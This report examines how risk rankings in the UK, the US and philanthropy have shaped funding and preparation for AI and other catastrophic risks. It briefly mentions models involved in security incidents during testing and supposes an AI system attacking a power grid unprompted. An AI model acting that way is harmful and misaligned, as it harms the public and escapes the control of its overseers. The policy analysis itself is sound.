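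The first four items add up to £415 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at about £600 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the total for AI safety and British technology firms had passed £700 million by the Budget on 28 October. The higher totals include money to help British companies grow, such as another £60 million for a fund that invests in AI firms.

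If the institute receives its £120 million within the same four years as the earlier £240 million, its budget for the period will rise by half.

About 70% of the £415 million goes to biological and cyber threats, which have scored entries in the register. This fits the register's treatment of AI as a driver of other risks, but there are other explanations. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presents the largest item, a new £100 million laboratory, as building on the 2023 Biological Security Strategy.

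The matrix score for cyber attacks on infrastructure has not changed since 2023, so a change in score does not explain the cyber funding either. The AI Security Institute received the second-largest sum, although the risk it works on has no score.

Events explain the UK's new funding better than the rankings do. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern had grown in the preceding months after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. These developments probably influenced the July register too.

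Not all of this is strictly spending on AI risk. The laboratory will use AI to spot outbreaks early and speed up vaccine development, and another £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. All of this work would be just as useful against a natural pandemic. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the laboratory up to £200 million between them, mostly as credits for using their models.

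### What the 2026 resilience report funds

If the register steered money towards AI, the effect would most likely show in the government's resilience work, which the same officials run. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, came out on the same day as the July register. It describes AI as a source of large, overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and says that the government will "continue to explore the challenges", but it allocates no money to them.

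The report gives only two sums for new spending on resilience, and neither is for AI. Up to £2.5 million is to support voluntary organisations in England until March 2029, and £3.5 million is for stronger emergency planning in five areas in 2026/27. The government was not necessarily neglecting AI, because it runs AI policy from another department, but this means that the people who write the register work largely apart from those who pay for AI safety.

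Officials claim more influence than this. In a policy paper on resilience, the UK government says that it has worked with departments to prevent risks, including where chronic risks such as climate change and AI could make acute ones worse. Such a claim is hard to check without a named project or spending figure.

The link between assessment and spending is clearer for ecosystem collapse than for AI. The government published a study of how the loss of species and the collapse of ecosystems could threaten national security, and has since commissioned a three-year research programme on the subject to develop indicators and early warnings. Ecosystem collapse is as slow and hard to score as many of AI's harms, so a risk can attract money without a place on the matrix. It probably helped that the study covered one danger and identified gaps in knowledge that research could fill.

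### How a score affects preparation

The register affects planning more than budgets. Officials turn its worst-case scenarios into planning assumptions, which describe the consequences the country should be ready for. In 2026 they checked 23 national capabilities against these assumptions, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results. Local emergency planners have done a similar exercise since 2024, on subjects such as evacuation, fuel shortages, floods, excess deaths and cyber attacks.

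The UK government set out the most specific published rule linking a risk score to a decision in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. If a risk changes, for example because its impact rises substantially after an update, it will become a priority for the national programme of emergency exercises. The government plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

AI has no score of its own, so it can trigger the rule only through another risk, whose score may not change even if AI makes that risk much likelier. The main practical effect of leaving AI off the matrix may therefore be that nobody has to rehearse for an AI emergency, rather than that AI work lacks funding.

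The impact score for water supplies rose from 1 to 5 in the 2026 register, which makes them a fair test of whether the government follows its rule. If it does, a water emergency should appear in the exercise programme within the next few years.

### The pandemic as a control case

Pandemic influenza was among the most serious risks on the British register for more than a decade, yet Britain was not ready for a pandemic in 2020. This suggests that a high ranking does not reliably lead to good preparation.

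The ranking was of some use. Departments wrote plans for influenza, rehearsed them, and kept a large stockpile of antiviral drugs. But Britain began buying the drugs in the mid-2000s, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, before the first public register appeared in 2008.

But the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared inadequately and for the wrong pandemic. The Cabinet Office now acknowledges that officials had based their worst-case scenario on influenza. Influenza antivirals do not work against a coronavirus, and because the government had not expected to contain the disease, its plans gave little help with decisions about mass testing or lockdowns.

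The larger changes came after Covid-19. Officials have widened pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. In autumn 2025 they held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, and in March 2026 they published a new pandemic strategy. Covid-19 and an inquiry whose recommendations ministers had to answer in public had much more influence on these changes than the rankings did. A higher score cannot explain them, because pandemics already ranked near the top.

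The Inquiry also asked the government for a better approach to risk assessment, and officials are reviewing the method, including how to consider several scenarios for each risk. They plan to start applying the results in 2027. They are also developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that looks at both the impact of a wider range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

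For AI, the choice of planning scenario matters more than further debate about its rank. Plans for a hostile state using AI to attack the power grid would be little help against an AI system that attacked without being told to, just as influenza plans were a poor guide to Covid-19.

Influenza is an imperfect comparison because officials had a century of pandemics to learn from. Even so, they chose too narrow a scenario. They would have much less evidence for choosing an AI scenario, so they would have even more reason to prepare for several.

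### The United States

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 clearly led to the assessment that RAND published in October 2024. Any AI spending that resulted from the Act or the assessment is much harder to find.

The most obvious policy to credit to RAND's report is the US AI Safety Institute, but the institute came first. President Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and his administration announced the institute within days. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024, also before RAND reported. Congress had passed the Act before any of this, but the Act does not provide for such an institute. Biden's officials were responding to the same rapid progress in AI as the British, whose summit took place the week the institute was announced.

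RAND's assessment, which described AI risk as "deeply uncertain" and probably growing, did not protect the existing policy. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than three months after the report, and in June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The election evidently influenced AI policy more than the assessment did.

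RAND's choice not to give a probability may also have made the assessment harder to use in budget debates, because an official could not cite it to show that AI deserves more money than, say, pandemics.

Trump's March 2025 order called for a National Risk Register to guide federal budgets. It links ranking to spending more explicitly than any British document does. Without the register's figures, it is impossible to tell whether the rankings have influenced budgets as intended.

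### Philanthropy

Foundations are freer than governments to move money towards whatever danger looks worst, and some compare causes openly. The most important for AI is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gives away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It asks how many people a problem affects and how badly, how much attention it already gets, and how far extra money could help.

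Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, argued that there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years, and that very few people were working on the dangers. In 2017 it granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. These decisions are better evidence of comparative reasoning than anything in the British or American record, because the funder weighed AI against other causes and gave its reasons.

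Open Philanthropy had already chosen AI when Toby Ord's table of existential risks came out in 2020 and the forecasting tournament took place in 2022, so neither ranking can count as an independent reason for the choice. Some of the influence runs the other way, because Open Philanthropy has also financed the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. That does not make the institute's figures wrong, and its superforecasters gave lower estimates than a worried funder might have hoped for.

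Funding decisions depend on more than the probability of a catastrophe. Work on a likely danger can still be a poor use of a grant if governments already spend billions on it or if nobody knows how to reduce it.

The Global Challenges Foundation did not spend its money in proportion to the probabilities it published in 2015. Its best-known project in the following years was a competition for better ways to govern the world and manage global risks, launched in 2016 with $5 million in prizes, rather than a project on AI. This fit its founder's emphasis on international cooperation, an approach that depends little on which risk ranks first.
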